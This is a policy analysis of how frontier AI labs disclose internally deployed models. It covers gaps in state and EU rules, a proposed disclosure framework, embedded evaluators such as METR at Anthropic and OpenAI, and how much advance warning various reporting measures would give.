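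The European rules are harder to interpret, and nobody has yet tested where their boundaries lie. They exempt systems built solely for scientific research, but Kwon and Casper think a company that uses AI to develop commercial models should not qualify for this exemption. The Act also treats a general-purpose model as being on the market once the company builds it into a system that it puts into service. On this reading, the rules cover most of the models labs use internally. But Kwon and Casper expect regulators to receive mainly a high-level description of a company's safety procedures for these models, because detailed reports depend on a market release.

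Kwon and Casper found three gaps that the rules share to varying degrees, two of which concern scope and timing. Neither state says how much internal use is "extensive", so a lab can treat a model as still in development while relying on it for research. On timing, a lab might assess a model in January, then retrain it and give it new tools every day in February. If the lab judges each change to be minor, it need not report any of them separately, although the model may be much more capable by March.

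The third gap is that regulators cannot check what they receive, because the states require summaries but not the test results behind them. New York makes large developers register, so officials know whom to ask but not which models exist. California has no register, but its law, unlike New York's, protects employees in safety roles who report concerns. A proposed federal law would let officials demand a company's code, data and weights, but they would first have to know that the company had something worth examining.

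### What labs could disclose

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, a 2026 workshop paper, proposes what the reports should contain. It sorts the information into four categories:

- **Capabilities:** test scores on AI research tasks, how internal models differ from public ones, and what share of the lab's internal AI computing goes to them.
- **Usage:** which tasks the models do and how long they work without supervision.
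- **Safety mitigations:** how the lab monitors the models and whether it has tried to defeat its own safeguards.
- **Governance:** who has access, which uses the lab forbids, and what it does when a model misbehaves.

The paper proposes that labs report every 90 days, or sooner if their use of internal models changes significantly. The public would get a summary, while regulators and trusted evaluators would get the details. A lab that could not provide everything would give priority to four items: how its internal models differ from public ones in important areas, what safeguards the internal models have, which worrying behaviours the lab watches for, and how much of the training process human experts review.

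Two of these would help reveal a growing lead. The comparison with public models would show roughly how large the gap was, and a fall in human review might show that AI was taking over the research. The share of computing devoted to internal models could be an even better sign, but the paper leaves it off the priority list and warns that rivals who saw a lab moving chips to internal research might hurry to do the same.

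Reports of this kind depend on the lab's honesty and judgement. In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's account of the risks of automated research and concluded that the evidence did not adequately support it. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that any reporting rule could stop a determined company from gaming it. He points out that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance document for California alongside its own safety policy. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose* expects more honesty from labs because a written record could embarrass them later, but that deterrent works only if someone eventually learns the truth.

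### Evaluators inside the labs

Anthropic has responded to this problem by letting outsiders see its work directly. In October 2026 it announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. METR cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of Anthropic's models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

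Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, reviews one chapter of Anthropic's risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. Reuters had reported days earlier that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. The labs also choose their own evaluators, so evaluators who want to be invited back have a reason to soften their criticism.

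OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. METR has also called for private interviews with staff. The interviews will be useful only if employees feel safe answering, which is less certain now that OpenAI has dismissed three safety researchers.

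In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects that six people cannot audit a frontier lab. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but Krell replies that bank examiners work in whole teams and follow procedures established over decades. His objection is a good reason not to treat a clean report as proof of safety, but it matters less for detecting a private lead, because a few people with access to test scores can notice that a new model is much stronger than the last.

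The White House accord of 29 September could extend outside checks to more companies. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* reports that six companies signed it, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Nvidia, and that President Trump called it "morally binding" rather than legally enforceable. Reuters reported on 3 December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The audits could miss a growing lead if they leave out unreleased models or check only whether a company follows its own procedures.

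### The cost of publishing what drives a speed-up

Deep access to Anthropic allowed METR to tell the public in its November assessment how much faster the company was progressing. According to The Indian Express, the assessment also listed three recent unreleased models. But Anthropic redacted much of the evidence about why its progress had sped up. In a statement reprinted by ETV Bharat, co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing this evidence risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the dangers that concerned METR. He also acknowledged that the evidence was commercially sensitive and that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

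Anthropic benefits from this secrecy, but the safety argument for it is still reasonable. If Anthropic published the method behind a speed-up, rivals could get one sooner. That would make it less likely that one lab pulls far ahead, but more likely that every lab moves too fast. People who fear concentrated power more than loss of control should therefore want more disclosure than Anthropic does.

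A lab can often warn outsiders without revealing its methods. Outsiders need to know that the pace of progress has doubled, how strong the internal models are, and how much of the research AI does, but they don't need the training recipe. Forecasts are harder to share without revealing methods, because judging whether the speed-up will last requires understanding what causes it. For example, METR's redacted analysis of possible bottlenecks would help outsiders forecast progress over the coming year, but it might also show rivals what to work on.

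OpenAI made a different choice when it published its perplexity figures. Pachocki admitted that the figures gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but thought shared safety measures were more urgent. The figures show OpenAI's progress without revealing its methods, so they probably help rivals much less than the evidence Anthropic removed.

### How much warning each measure would give

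Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview 42 days before the company announced it. A useful test of these proposals is whether they would have told outsiders anything during that time, because otherwise they would have given no extra warning.

| Measure | When outsiders would learn of such a model | Direct effect on the internal-public gap |
|---|---|---|
| Tests or reports required before release | No earlier | May widen it by delaying release |
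| Withholding the model for longer | No earlier | Widens it |
| Report every 90 days | After 45 days on average, and 90 at most | None |
| Report when internal use begins | At once | None |
| Embedded evaluators | Within days for the evaluators, later for the public | None |
| Wait of 60–90 days before using the model for AI research | No earlier, unless the lab must report the wait | Slows its growth |

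A fixed 90-day schedule would have revealed Mythos, on average, three days later than Anthropic did voluntarily. It would mainly help with a lab that intended to say nothing. The quarterly summaries that California requires are even weaker as a public warning, because only officials see them.

Reports at the start of internal use would do much more, and Anthropic's proposals have moved in that direction. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes the company's June proposal for a public risk report at least every six months and inspections before release. By November, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei wanted labs to assess a new frontier model's risks whenever they began training it or using it internally. He also wanted regulators to be able to block internal use, not just release. METR had recommended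 in January 2025 that labs test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use.

Embedded evaluators are the best available check on such reports, but they are slow to inform the public. METR published its assessment 85 days after starting work at Anthropic, and between five weeks and three months after Anthropic finished training Model 3. Most of that delay would disappear if labs published a short notice whenever their staff started using a substantially stronger model, and evaluators were free to contradict it. Labs would not have to reveal how they built the model.
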